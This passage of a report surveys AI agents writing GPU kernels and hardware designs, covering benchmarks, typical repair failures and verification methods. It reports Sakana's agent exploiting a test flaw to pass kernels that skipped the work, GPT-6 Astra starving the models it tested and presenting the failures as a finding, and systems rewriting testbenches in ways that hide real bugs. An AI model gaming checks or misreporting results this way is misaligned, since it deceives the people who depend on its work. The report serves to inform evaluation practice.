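Both the speed measurement and the correctness check are easy to get wrong. A GPU works independently of the main processor, so a timer that doesn't wait for the GPU to finish measures only how long it took to send the request. The correctness check can fail in stranger ways. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an agent called the AI CUDA Engineer and said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Outsiders soon found that one kernel with a reported speedup of about 150 times was three times slower than the original code.

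The fault was in how the test reused memory. The harness computed the right answer first, then released the memory that held it. The agent's kernel could then receive the same block for its own output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that did almost no work would pass the check and finish almost instantly. Sakana acknowledged the flaw and revised its results. Nobody had told the agent to cheat, but it searched for whatever raised the score, and the flawed check rewarded kernels that skipped the work. Filling the memory with junk values before each run would have prevented this particular exploit.

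Other results have held up better. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by repeatedly changing and measuring them, sped up a kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, cutting the model's total training time by 1%. Google used the kernel in its own work, so this is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score. In January 2026 Anthropic described a hiring test in which applicants speed up code for a simulated AI accelerator. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human results within the two-hour limit, although people with unlimited time could do better. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization tasks.

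Agents have been less successful at work inside the labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform on tasks from the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models for users. This software includes fast kernels, but its other parts rarely have as clear a target as a kernel does.

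### Work that people would accept

Agents' patches often pass the tests but still aren't good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, rejected half of the SWE-bench patches that had passed, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Maintainers also rejected some human-written patches that their projects had merged, but METR's estimate was still about half after adjusting for this. The patches came from agents that are now at least a year old, so the share may well have fallen since.

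Tests check what a program does today on the inputs somebody thought of, but they don't measure maintainability, which is how safely the next person can change the program. Suppose a shop's software calculates sales tax in one function, and an agent adds a refund page by copying the formula instead of calling that function. Every test passes, but when the tax rate changes a year later and a programmer updates only the original, the refund page still uses the old rate. Carlini noticed that models often rewrite functions that already exist, so one agent had the job of merging duplicates. Such disorder makes code harder for both agents and people to work on, and it may be part of why the compiler became so hard to extend.

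Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, graded models on its own staff's non-programming work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that in October the best models met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work, but that they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

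In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the standard on any task either. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, and preferred their own output to better human work. A model with a partial score can still bring real savings, and Epoch has already handed over one job, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got them right the first time.

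Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, even though some of the company's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day. That is hard to reconcile with a horizon of 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from such internal data that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the METR-style horizon at 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the METR figures from a general index of model ability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the gap is probably real.

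METR would expect a gap, though perhaps not one this large. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human times measure how long the tasks take a newcomer. An employee who knows the codebase might finish a task that METR rates at two hours much sooner. Earlier METR studies also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running tests on it.

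METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving on this kind of task too. METR rated models of a year ago "clearly below the bar" and now places Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

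## Writing and repairing circuit code

Coding agents do much worse when the code describes a circuit. The open-source agent OpenHands, running the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, scored 69.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same agent and model solved 32.3% of 511 issues from hardware projects.

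### Lines that take effect together

Suppose an engineer wants the 8-bit adder to raise a flag whenever the sum no longer fits in eight bits. This looks right:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
  y    <= a + b;
  over <= (y > 255);
end
```

Read as a program, it stores the sum in `y` and then checks it. In the circuit, the comparison uses the value that `y` held before the clock edge, so the flag describes the previous sum. If `y` starts at 0:

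| Clock edge | `a`, `b` | `y` afterwards | `over` afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200, 100 | 300 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | 0 |

After the second edge, the circuit flags 3 as too big for eight bits. Writing `over <= (a + b > 255);` fixes this, because both registers then depend on the same inputs.

Verilog also has a plain `=`, which updates the variable on its left immediately. Using `=` in both lines would make the flag correct, but another clocked block that reads `y` could get either the old or the new value, depending on which block the simulator runs first.

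The original bug is also easy to miss in testing. The flag is only one tick late, so the circuit will pass a testbench that holds each pair of inputs for two ticks before checking. A program usually waits for a function to finish before using its result, but the next block in a circuit reads the flag on a particular tick, whether or not the value is ready.

Models also have far less RTL to learn from. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard code collections hold 100 to 1,000 times fewer files of Verilog and its extension SystemVerilog than of Python. *RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that public RTL usually lacks a matching specification and testbench. This makes the code hard to turn into exercises that a computer can mark.

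### Short exercises

In the two most widely used benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM, a model reads a description of one module (a self-contained block of circuit) and writes the Verilog for it. A testbench then checks whether the code is right. VerilogEval has 156 designs that average 16 lines, and RTLLM has 50 that average 48. Wang and colleagues put the best single-attempt score on VerilogEval at nearly 88%, so that benchmark no longer separates good models well.

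Newer suites cover more of an engineer's job. Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP) has 783 problems in 13 categories, including finishing incomplete code, modifying a working module, fixing bugs, writing tests and answering technical questions. ChipBench has a mix of RTL writing tasks and is a more modest advance on VerilogEval.

HORIZON, NVIDIA's accept-or-reject harness for circuit design, eventually reached 100% on all of these suites, including the nine CVDP categories that involve writing code or tests. Yu and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.3 and no human help. After one iteration it had passed 47.8% of the tasks. The hard categories took dozens more:

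| Suite or category | Passed after first iteration | Iterations to 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VerilogEval | 86.2% | 2 |
| RTLLM | 78.0% | 2 |
| ChipBench | 20.0% | 5 |
| CVDP: fixing bugs | 25.7% | 13 |
| CVDP: adding output checks to a testbench | 3.8% | 19 |
| CVDP: writing RTL from a specification | 19.2% | 24 |
| CVDP: modifying RTL | 10.9% | 36 |
| CVDP: completing RTL | 3.2% | 82 |

The first column isn't a fair measure of the model alone, because the agent could choose to leave debugging for later. One ChipBench task never passed, which Yu and colleagues traced to a mismatch between the task's description and its test. They counted the task as solved.

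HORIZON's agent scored 100% on the same tests it had used for debugging. After each iteration, it could read the simulator's messages, the evaluation logs and traces of the failures. SWE-bench, in contrast, withholds its tests until the agent has submitted a patch. HORIZON's result shows that a model with enough attempts and detailed error messages can make short circuits pass a known set of tests. This is useful, since engineers also debug from logs, but nobody knows how many of the circuits would fail a new set of tests.

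In the tasks where the agent wrote test inputs, those inputs exercised 97.9% of each design on average. The agent stopped there because the benchmark already counted the tasks as passed.

### Rebuilding a circuit from a description

RTL-BenchLS replaces testbenches with formal equivalence checking, in which a computer proves that two circuits always behave alike. It contains 10,028 Verilog designs, the longest of which is nearly 500 lines. About a tenth come from real projects, and the rest come from collections of model-written code.

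Wang and colleagues needed no specifications because each design serves as its own answer key. In the main task, a model describes a circuit in English and then rebuilds it from that description alone. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, successfully rebuilt 23.1% of a 420-design sample. It rebuilt 62.2% of VerilogEval's designs in the same task, so much of the difficulty comes from the larger circuits.

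One design computed a checksum with feedback at bit positions 0, 5 and 12. GPT-4o's description mentioned only "certain bits", and the circuit rebuilt from it was wrong. DeepSeek V3.2 listed the three positions and succeeded. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 52.1% when it could write the description as a Python program instead of in English. Plain English, which most specifications use, seems to be a poor way for a model to describe a circuit precisely.

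In a second task, the model describes and restores a hidden part of a design, and the best score was 28.2%. On 108 real bugs, the best score was 12.0%, even though the models received the faulty code and didn't have to search for it. Few of the failures in either task were syntax errors. Across the benchmark, most of the code that compiled but failed had errors in arithmetic, bit widths, or control logic, such as a missing state. Timing mistakes like the late flag were less common.

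These scores are weak evidence about current agents, because most of the models came out in 2025 or earlier and all of them worked without tools. The repair score may also be too low, because the equivalence check accepts only repairs that behave the same as the developers' fix, which leaves little room for different fixes that engineers might accept. One bug in Ibex, a small RISC-V core, needed a single `+2` changed to `+1`. GPT-4o changed every `+2` in the code and broke other parts of the circuit. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right spot but added a special case, and the check rejected that too.

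### Real bugs in whole projects

HWE-Bench is closer to an engineer's daily work. Cui and colleagues started with over 30,000 proposed changes to six open-source hardware projects and kept 417 that fix real bugs. The agent gets a bug report, the whole repository and six hours to produce a patch. It can compile and simulate the design but never sees the final test, which fails on the buggy code and passes with the developers' fix.

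GPT-5.4, running in Codex, fixed 70.7% of the bugs, the best result of the seven models in the April 2026 paper. Scores varied widely by project:

| Project | What it is | Bugs | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVA6 | RISC-V core | 35 | 97% | 86% | 80% |
| Caliptra | Security block for larger chips | 16 | 94% | 88% | 63% |
| Ibex | Small RISC-V core | 35 | 91% | 83% | 54% |
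| XiangShan | High-performance RISC-V processor | 54 | 69% | 67% | 41% |
| OpenTitan | Security system-on-chip | 245 | 64% | 64% | 43% |
| Rocket Chip | Generator of RISC-V systems | 32 | 63% | 59% | 44% |
| All | | 417 | 71% | 68% | 48% |

A system-on-chip combines processors, memory and other units on one chip, so its bugs often involve several modules. Well over half of the bugs come from OpenTitan.

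GPT-5.4 did about equally well on Rocket Chip, which has 47,000 lines of code, and OpenTitan, which has 1.5 million, so the amount of code matters less than one might expect. More than 40% of Rocket Chip's bugs concern how modules are configured or connected, and these bugs often cause symptoms in a module that works correctly.

The models' scores also varied more than they do on software. Those with published scores on SWE-bench Verified are within 8 percentage points of each other, while the best and worst on HWE-Bench are 23 points apart. All seven models failed to fix the same 45 bugs. The projects are public, so models may have seen some of the fixes during training, which would inflate the scores.

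### Why repairs fail

Many failed patches edit the code where the symptom appears instead of the code that causes it. In Ibex, a bug in how illegal instructions were reported showed up in the controller, so agents kept editing the controller, although the fault was in the instruction fetch stage. In XiangShan, a unit that translates memory addresses had the wrong address width. Agents rewrote the unit, but the developers had fixed the bug by changing one definition in another file. Searching for words from the bug report makes this mistake more likely, because users describe what they saw.

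An agent can find the right module and still write a faulty patch if it misunderstands the rules that the module has to follow. Two blocks often pass data with a handshake, in which the sender signals that the data is valid and the receiver signals that it is ready. Some patches corrected only one side of the handshake. Others cleared only part of a processor's state after it abandoned a series of instructions. These patches compile, and their faults appear only in certain sequences of events.

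Cui and colleagues call the third kind of failure a coordination failure. A register in OpenTitan is defined in the RTL, in a separate description file and in code that a script generates from that file. In one case, several agents corrected the RTL but didn't update the description file or the generated code, so the test still failed. Ordinary software also includes generated files, but its bug fixes seldom depend on them.

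Working style affected which of these mistakes an agent made. The Claude models rarely compiled or simulated anything. They made small patches, mostly in the right files, but tended to miss faults that appear only when the circuit runs. GPT-5.4 searched much more widely, averaging 78 tool calls per bug to Opus 4.6's 20. It also cost $1.81 per bug, compared with $0.51 for Opus 4.6, for a gain of less than three percentage points.

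### Later models and recorded signals

By October 2026, newer and cheaper models had caught up. In *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair*, Du, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 388 of the HWE-Bench bugs, leaving out 29 from OpenTitan that they couldn't run. They tested each model first with an ordinary harness and then with tools for studying waveforms, the signal traces a simulator records.

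| Model | Ordinary harness | With waveform tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 273 (70%) | 312 (80%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 258 (66%) | 303 (78%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 243 (63%) | 297 (77%) |

Even if DeepSeek V4 Flash had repaired none of the 29 missing bugs, its 312 repairs would be 75% of the full benchmark, more than GPT-5.4's 70.7%. Du and colleagues didn't test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best agents available now could well score higher.

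Their harness attacks the failures that Cui and colleagues found. Since the real test is hidden, the agent first has to reproduce the bug:

1. The agent extracts three things from the report: the conditions under which the bug appears, the event that triggers it and the behavior that should have followed.
2. It runs a simulation and accepts it only if the waveform shows the conditions, the trigger and the wrong behavior.
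3. Starting from the wrong signal, it traces backward through the logic that was active at that moment, until it has a likely cause.
4. It drafts a fix and looks for connected places that need the same change.
5. It replays the simulation. The trigger still has to occur, and the wrong behavior has to be gone.

Without the check on the trigger, a patch could appear to work simply by preventing the situation in which the bug occurs.

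Finding the connected places takes more than a text search, because one line of hardware code can create many copies of a module. One buffer module in CVA6 appears once in the source and 60 times in the finished design. When Du and colleagues switched off parts of the harness in turn, they found that the search for connected changes, together with the replay, contributed more than the waveform tools. This suggests that incomplete fixes were a bigger problem than undiscovered causes.

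Agents fail to fix some bugs for reasons unrelated to skill. In one Ibex task, the hidden test uses three ports that don't exist in the buggy version, and nothing the agent can see gives their names. Other failures happen because the agent doesn't know how the signals are supposed to behave, which a waveform doesn't show. In one XiangShan task, the agent found the comparison that was holding up a memory read, but thought a pointer was empty because an assignment was missing. The developers instead changed what the pointer refers to, which took edits to eleven files.

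### What one error log adds

Zou and colleagues' benchmark, Phoenix-bench, draws on many more projects (114), and agents score much lower on it. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 solved 38.6% of the issues and Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 38.0%. When Claude Code could read the log of the failed test and revise its patch once, it solved 84.0%.

Zou and colleagues attribute the low first score to the structure of hardware. Software agents typically follow one function call to the next, but a fault in a circuit spreads along signals through modules that all run at once. The median fix in Phoenix-bench changes 63 lines in three files, compared with seven lines in one file for SWE-bench Verified.

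That explanation plausibly accounts for only part of the jump to 84%, because a model doesn't learn how signals travel from one log. The log identifies the faulty line and often gives the expected width or value. Some of the original issues probably left out details that the test required. HWE-Bench has less of this problem, since Cui and colleagues rewrote each bug report to match what its test checks. This may be one reason its scores are so much higher.

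Giving the agent a list of the files to change hardly helped. With the list, Claude Code solved 120 issues it had previously failed but failed 113 it had previously solved, a net gain of seven. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Zou and colleagues also blame the list, which included file names but no description of what was wrong in the files, and so encouraged needless edits.

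### Choosing a hardware language

Engineers can also describe a circuit in another language and convert it to Verilog. VHDL is similar to Verilog but has stricter rules. Chisel and PyMTL3 let engineers write a Scala or Python program that generates a circuit. In Bluespec, they write rules that a compiler schedules. High-level synthesis (HLS) generates a circuit from an ordinary algorithm written in C.

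*From Natural Language to Silicon* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the six options on 202 tasks from VerilogEval and RTLLM. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 each made one attempt at each task and had up to two chances to repair the resulting Verilog. The table counts every task, including those whose code never reached the simulator.

| Language | Reached simulation | Passed, average | Passed, worst to best model |
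| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verilog | 100% | 85% | 83–88% |
| VHDL | 82% | 62% | 50–70% |
| Chisel | 68% | 53% | 51–56% |
| Bluespec | 74% | 53% | 43–62% |
| PyMTL3 | 61% | 43% | 27–55% |
| C with HLS | 99% | 5% | 3–10% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the language matters more than the model, and call this the representation bottleneck. Languages that are easier for people can be harder for models, probably because models have fewer public examples to learn from. But their comparison of models counts only designs that reached simulation. Over all 202 tasks, GPT-5.4 passed twice as many in PyMTL3 as Gemini 3 Flash, so the choice of model also matters a lot in a rare language.

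The score for C is misleading. Nearly all of the C code converted to Verilog, but the converted circuits need a start signal and output another signal when they are done. The testbenches expected circuits without those signals, so almost every circuit failed. *Benchmarking Agentic HLS Design Tasks With HLS-Eval* (Abi-Karam and Hao, 2026) used tests written for C. A small open model that could compile and test its own code, gpt-oss-120b, solved over 90% of the tasks on the first attempt and all of them within ten. Those tasks were simple, and the tests checked only whether the circuit worked. Making an HLS circuit fast takes much more expertise.

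The language also seems to matter less when an agent edits an existing project. GPT-5.4 fixed a similar share of the bugs in XiangShan, which uses Chisel, and OpenTitan, which uses SystemVerilog. An agent working in a large Chisel project can imitate thousands of lines of working Chisel. For a new design with no such code, Verilog is the safer choice for now.

### Passing without reading the circuit

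An agent can also pass a test about a circuit while hardly looking at the circuit. *HWRE-BENCH* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol a specification and a netlist of about 2,000 gates with eight planted defects. The agent had to write a testbench that accepted the correct design and rejected the faulty ones, and give an example that exposed each defect.

With the original instructions, the agent spent 33% of its tool calls analyzing the netlist. Zhou and colleagues then shortened the instructions, described the circuit as a black box and asked for a reference model. The share fell to 2%, and the agent instead wrote a model from the specification and compared the model's outputs with the circuit's. It passed in six of nine runs with the original instructions and three of five with the new ones.

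With so few runs, we could easily miss a real difference in the pass rate. The change in method is much clearer, but the pass rate doesn't show it. Comparing outputs may be adequate for finding defects, but an engineer who needs someone to modify the circuit would want to know which method the agent had used.

In a separate trial, Claude Opus 5.5 received only the layout of a small AI circuit, with its internal names removed. In under ten minutes, it wrote RTL that matched the original over more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. The agent identified the circuit's main functions along the way, but the match alone doesn't show that it understood the circuit, because a gate-by-gate copy of the layout would have matched just as well.

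## Checking that a circuit is correct

An agent that designs a new circuit has to write most of its tests itself, whereas benchmarks come with a final test. Krishna and colleagues found that Design Conductor used more tokens on verification and timing closure than on any other work. The agent can test modules one at a time, compare the whole design with a reference model, measure which situations the tests cover, and prove that certain mistakes are impossible.

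### Testing modules and whole programs

The weakest check is a testbench for a single module, like the one for the adder. Design Conductor writes one for every module and doesn't move on until the module passes. These tests run quickly, and a failure points to a small amount of code. But they miss mistakes in how modules work together and mistakes on inputs the test's author didn't try. Tests written by people are often incomplete too. *NotSoTiny* (2025) reports that the median testbench in the open hardware projects it examined exercised only about 67% of the design. The median project had one assertion, a statement that raises an error if it is ever false.

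To check a whole processor, an agent can run the same program on the circuit and on a reference model. For VerCore, the reference was Spike, a standard simulator of the RISC-V instruction set. Spike executes instructions one at a time, without a pipeline, so it can't share VerCore's pipeline bugs. The testbench compared VerCore's register contents and memory accesses with Spike's throughout the program. Comparing only the final output would miss errors that didn't affect it and make others hard to trace, because the fault may have occurred millions of instructions earlier.

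### A jump that didn't cancel the next instruction

VerCore handles an instruction in five stages. It fetches the instruction, decodes it, executes it, accesses memory and writes the result to a register. Each stage normally takes one clock tick, and up to five instructions are in progress at once. When a jump takes effect, the processor has already fetched the instruction that follows the jump in memory. It has to cancel that instruction, a step engineers call flushing the pipeline.

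In one test program, the instruction at address 0x2008 jumped to 0x2020, so the instructions at 0x200c and 0x2010 should never have run. (The prefix 0x marks hexadecimal numbers.) The testbench found a mismatch at register write number 3, where Spike had written 0x3224 to register x2 but VerCore had written 0x300c to x5.

The agent converted the signal trace to a table of 26 rows and 403 signals and used Python to list VerCore's register writes next to Spike's. It then decoded the instructions around the mismatch, noticed the jump and followed the pipeline tick by tick:

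| Simulated time | What VerCore did | What it should have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85,000 | Executed the jump, with the signal `branch_taken` at 1 and the target at 0x2020 | The same |
| 95,000 | Executed the instruction from 0x200c | Left the execute stage empty |
| 115,000 | Wrote 0x300c to x5 | Written nothing for this instruction |

VerCore had detected the jump and computed the right target, but its flush logic had failed to cancel the next instruction. The wrong value, 0x300c, fits this diagnosis because the stray instruction adds a constant (0x1000) to its own address (0x200c). Krishna and colleagues report that the agent repeated this process of comparing, tracing and fixing until VerCore matched Spike on many programs, including CoreMark.

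This bug was easy to expose because nearly every program jumps within its first few instructions. A rarer bug might appear only after an unusual sequence of events that none of the test programs contains. Spike also can't reveal when an instruction gives the right result but takes too many ticks.

Longer programs help find rare bugs. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had agents improve an existing RISC-V processor and judged the results in an environment that the agents couldn't access or change. Each new version had to pass short unit tests and 128 excerpts from a standard benchmark suite, each 30 million instructions long. For the final design, the researchers used FPGAs to run the full suite of more than 30 trillion instructions, nearly 8,000 times as many as in the excerpts. Even this run could miss bugs, because ordinary programs are rarely designed to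 trigger them.

### What 918,000 tests can show

The second version of Design Conductor also built a circuit that adds and subtracts 32-bit floating-point numbers, the format computers use for most decimal arithmetic. The agent tested 918,000 of the 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, or about 5 in every 100 trillion. It calculated the expected answers with a model based on NumPy, a widely used Python library. Because of this testing, the small circuit used about twice as many tokens as the whole of VerCore.

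Such a tiny sample can still be good evidence, because the circuit treats large groups of inputs alike. It shifts the smaller number to line up the two, adds or subtracts, shifts the result back and rounds it. A mistake in one of these steps usually affects a large share of the inputs. If a bug affects a fraction `f` of all inputs, the chance that `N` random tests all miss it is

```text
P(miss) = (1 - f)^N
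```

For a bug that affects one input in 100,000, 918,000 random tests would miss it only about 0.01% of the time.

Random tests are likely to miss special cases, such as adding a number to its own negative. The result is zero, so the circuit has nothing to shift back. Only about one random pair in 4.3 billion has this form, so a set of 918,000 would probably not include one. Someone who knows how adders work can write one by hand. Design Conductor's test set combined random inputs with corner cases like this.

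The number of tests needed also depends on the circuit. Design Conductor's encryption core takes a 128-bit key and a 128-bit data block, so it has 2^256 possible inputs. The agent tried about 100,000 random ones, along with official test values. But the core contains 160 copies of a 256-entry table, and each encryption looks up one entry in every copy. The random tests therefore reached each entry in each copy about 390 times on average, and a wrong entry changes the output.

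Proving that a circuit is correct is worth the trouble for arithmetic units, because some bugs have no obvious corner case to test and are too rare for random tests to find reliably. Intel's original Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions because a lookup table lacked five entries. Intel estimated that the fault affected one random division in nine billion, so 918,000 random tests would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

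### Coverage

Coverage measures how much of a design the tests have exercised, such as the share of code lines that ran. It is good for finding untested code, but a test can run a line without properly checking the result. For the 8-bit adder, the single test 1 + 2 runs every line, so coverage is 100%, but the test passes even if the output is one bit too narrow.

Engineers therefore also list situations that the tests should reach, such as a sum above 255, and the simulator records which of them occurred. The list includes only situations that somebody thought of. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single coverage measure can show that verification is complete.

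Tests in mature projects have gaps too. *Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) describes one in OpenTitan's test environment for a block that produces timed pulses. If a pulse has the wrong period, the checker discards it instead of reporting an error, so a bug that changes the period can pass every test.

Agents have trouble building good test environments from scratch. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave them 95 designs whose RTL they couldn't see. For each design, the agents received the specification, the input and output names, and access to a simulation of the hidden circuit. They had to write a complete testbench that accepted the correct design and caught planted bugs, with ten faulty versions of each design. Success also required high coverage and an accurate reference model. Codex with GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 20 of the designs, and Claude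 Code with Opus 5.5 on 16.

Tests with high coverage often missed bugs. For example, one faulty queue drops repeated data. A testbench that sends a different number each time could run every line of the queue's code without exposing the bug. Many failures began with an incomplete list of features to test. *UCAgent* (2026) addresses this by splitting verification into 31 stages and linking each requirement to coverage points and tests. These links are hard to maintain because models tend to rename features from one stage to the next.

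Agents usually run tests. In *EmbedGym* (2026), a firmware benchmark, they used the simulator in 96.8% of the failed runs analyzed, but 34.9% of those failures came from testing only normal inputs.

Telling an agent what its tests have missed can help it catch many more wrong circuits. *AutoVeriFix* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 write a Python reference model and test inputs, and a separate session write the Verilog. On RTLLM, 28.4% of the circuits that passed the tests were wrong. When the harness listed the lines of the Python model that hadn't run and asked for more tests, the figure fell to 7.6%. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the effect may be smaller for current models.

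### Proving that a property always holds

For formal verification, an engineer or agent writes an assertion, and a tool tries to prove that the circuit can never violate it. For the adder, the assertion could be:

```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  ##1 y == $past(a) + $past(b));
```

Here `##1` means one tick later, and `$past(a)` is the value of `a` on the previous tick. The tool combines the circuit and the opposite of the assertion into one logical formula, then searches for values that satisfy it. If it finds some, they form a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that breaks the assertion. If none exist, the assertion is true for every input.

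Most circuits also have memory, so the proof has to cover any length of time. One method, k-induction, has two steps. The tool first proves that the assertion holds for the first `k` ticks after a reset. It then proves that whenever the assertion holds for `k` ticks in a row, it also holds on the next tick.

The difficulty is the number of possible states. VerCore has 31 writable registers of 32 bits each, which alone can hold 2^992 combinations of values. The tool doesn't go through them one by one, but it can still run out of time. Engineers therefore often prove properties only for single blocks or for a limited number of clock ticks.

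A proof can also succeed without showing much about the circuit. A rule of the form "if A happens, B follows" is true of any circuit in which A never happens. If an engineer tells the tool to ignore certain inputs, the proof doesn't apply to a chip that receives them.

The assertion above has a subtler flaw. Verilog chooses the width of a calculation from the signals involved. If the designer wrongly gives `y` eight bits, the tool also calculates the expected sum in eight bits. For 200 + 100, it compares 44 with 44, so it proves the faulty adder correct. Writing `9'd0 + $past(a) + $past(b)` forces a nine-bit sum and exposes the bug.

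Models are better at fixing an assertion's syntax than its meaning. In *From Language to Logic* (2026), agents revised their assertions using feedback from a formal tool. They corrected 59.3% of the syntax failures but fully recovered only 20 of the 101 specifications with disproved assertions.

Counterexamples can also guide repairs to the circuit. In *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, Tran (2026) passed them back to a model until k-induction succeeded or the budget ran out. The system fixed a real bug in an arithmetic unit, but a result on one small circuit shows only that the idea can work. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) applies a similar method to a RISC-V processor, where a fix may change several lines of code. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) reports that running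 the proof tool took 4% of the total time with one model and 13% with another, so this step isn't always the slow part.

### When circuit and tests share a mistake

If the adder's specification omits the output width, an agent may assume eight bits for both the circuit and the reference model. Their outputs then match for every possible input, so even exhaustive testing can't reveal the mistake.

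When the same agent writes both a circuit and its checks, it can misread the specification the same way in both. Separate sessions of one model may also misread a sentence in the same way. According to *Redwood* (2026), Architect Labs' AI system wrote the accelerator's RTL, test environments and formal proofs, all from one specification by two human architects.

Automatic repairs can add or hide bugs, because when a circuit and its testbench disagree, either could be wrong. In one case in *VHDLSuite* (2026), a model wrote both and put a wrong constant in the testbench. It corrected the constant in the third round, but changing the circuit to match the testbench would have broken a working circuit. In *PRO-V-R1* (2025), a second model decides which one is wrong, and the system can revise the testbench until it matches the circuit. If the second model wrongly blames the testbench, the revision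 hides a real bug.

The best protection is a reference that existed before the project. Spike, NumPy and the official encryption test values were all made by people who had no part in Design Conductor's circuits. But new kinds of circuit often lack an exact reference. For VerTQ, an AI accelerator, Design Conductor used Python models whose results differed slightly from the circuit's because of rounding. The agent had to trace each difference to see whether it mattered. Most were harmless, but the agent found an error in a unit that calculates exponentials.

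If no reference exists, the harness can separate writing the circuit from writing its tests. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) generates tests from the specification alone, without showing the model the circuit. Tan and colleagues also used different languages for the two tasks, because GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes in Python than in Verilog. This helps with coding errors, but not if the circuit and the tests are both based on a misreading of the specification.

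Another system, CorrectBench, has a model write several imperfect circuits from the same specification. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) explains that if a testbench rejects most of them, the testbench is probably wrong. This method also fails if most of the circuits contain the same misreading of the specification as the testbench.

People can supply the most important checks. Krishna and colleagues expect design teams to do more of the verification work up front, so that the agent starts with a test of the whole system. For the adder, stating that 200 + 100 must give 300 would be enough.

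Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues measured how many bugs a separate reader can find. They planted 564 bugs in four OpenTitan blocks, and 241 of them passed every test. They then removed duplicates, changes that made no difference, bugs that the tests never triggered and some unsuitable cases, which left 68.

Claude Opus 5.5 compared recorded signals from the passing tests with the specification, without seeing the RTL, and noticed 55 of the 68 bugs. Another session turned its findings into assertions, which a formal tool used to confirm 41 bugs. Assertions based only on the specification and signal names caught 11. The full system also used extracts of the RTL to write its assertions and ran separately for each bug, so the recorded signals may not explain the whole improvement.

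Of the 167 assertions, 71 caught a planted bug, and 86 were false alarms that also failed on the original design. The researchers could separate the two groups automatically because they had the original design, but on a real project an engineer would have to judge every failure. Most of the false alarms stated a documented requirement that OpenTitan's circuit doesn't follow. When the model checked the four original designs, it reported nine anomalies, all of them real contradictions between the documentation and the circuit.

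### A chain of proofs from program to gates

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes an attempt to replace human review with proof. Hickey directed five long-running Claude agents, which built a compiler, a small system for running several programs at once, and a chip design with a RISC-V processor that Hickey has submitted for manufacture. The agents built these in seven days, near the end of a five-week project that was mostly mathematics. Hickey reviewed none of the proofs, and no person wrote any RTL.

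The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. A persuasive but wrong proof doesn't pass, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. But Lean covers only some of the layers:

| Layer | What the check establishes | Checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler | The translation preserves the behavior of the language's control constructs | Lean |
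| Switching network | The routing schedule works as a 1990 theorem states | Lean |
| Generated circuit blocks | The blocks match their specification | Lean |
| Verilog | The code matches the generated blocks | Equivalence checking |
| Gates | The netlist matches the Verilog | Equivalence checking |

Hickey used Yosys instead of Lean for the last two steps because no public tool translates general Verilog into Lean. Readers therefore also have to trust Yosys.

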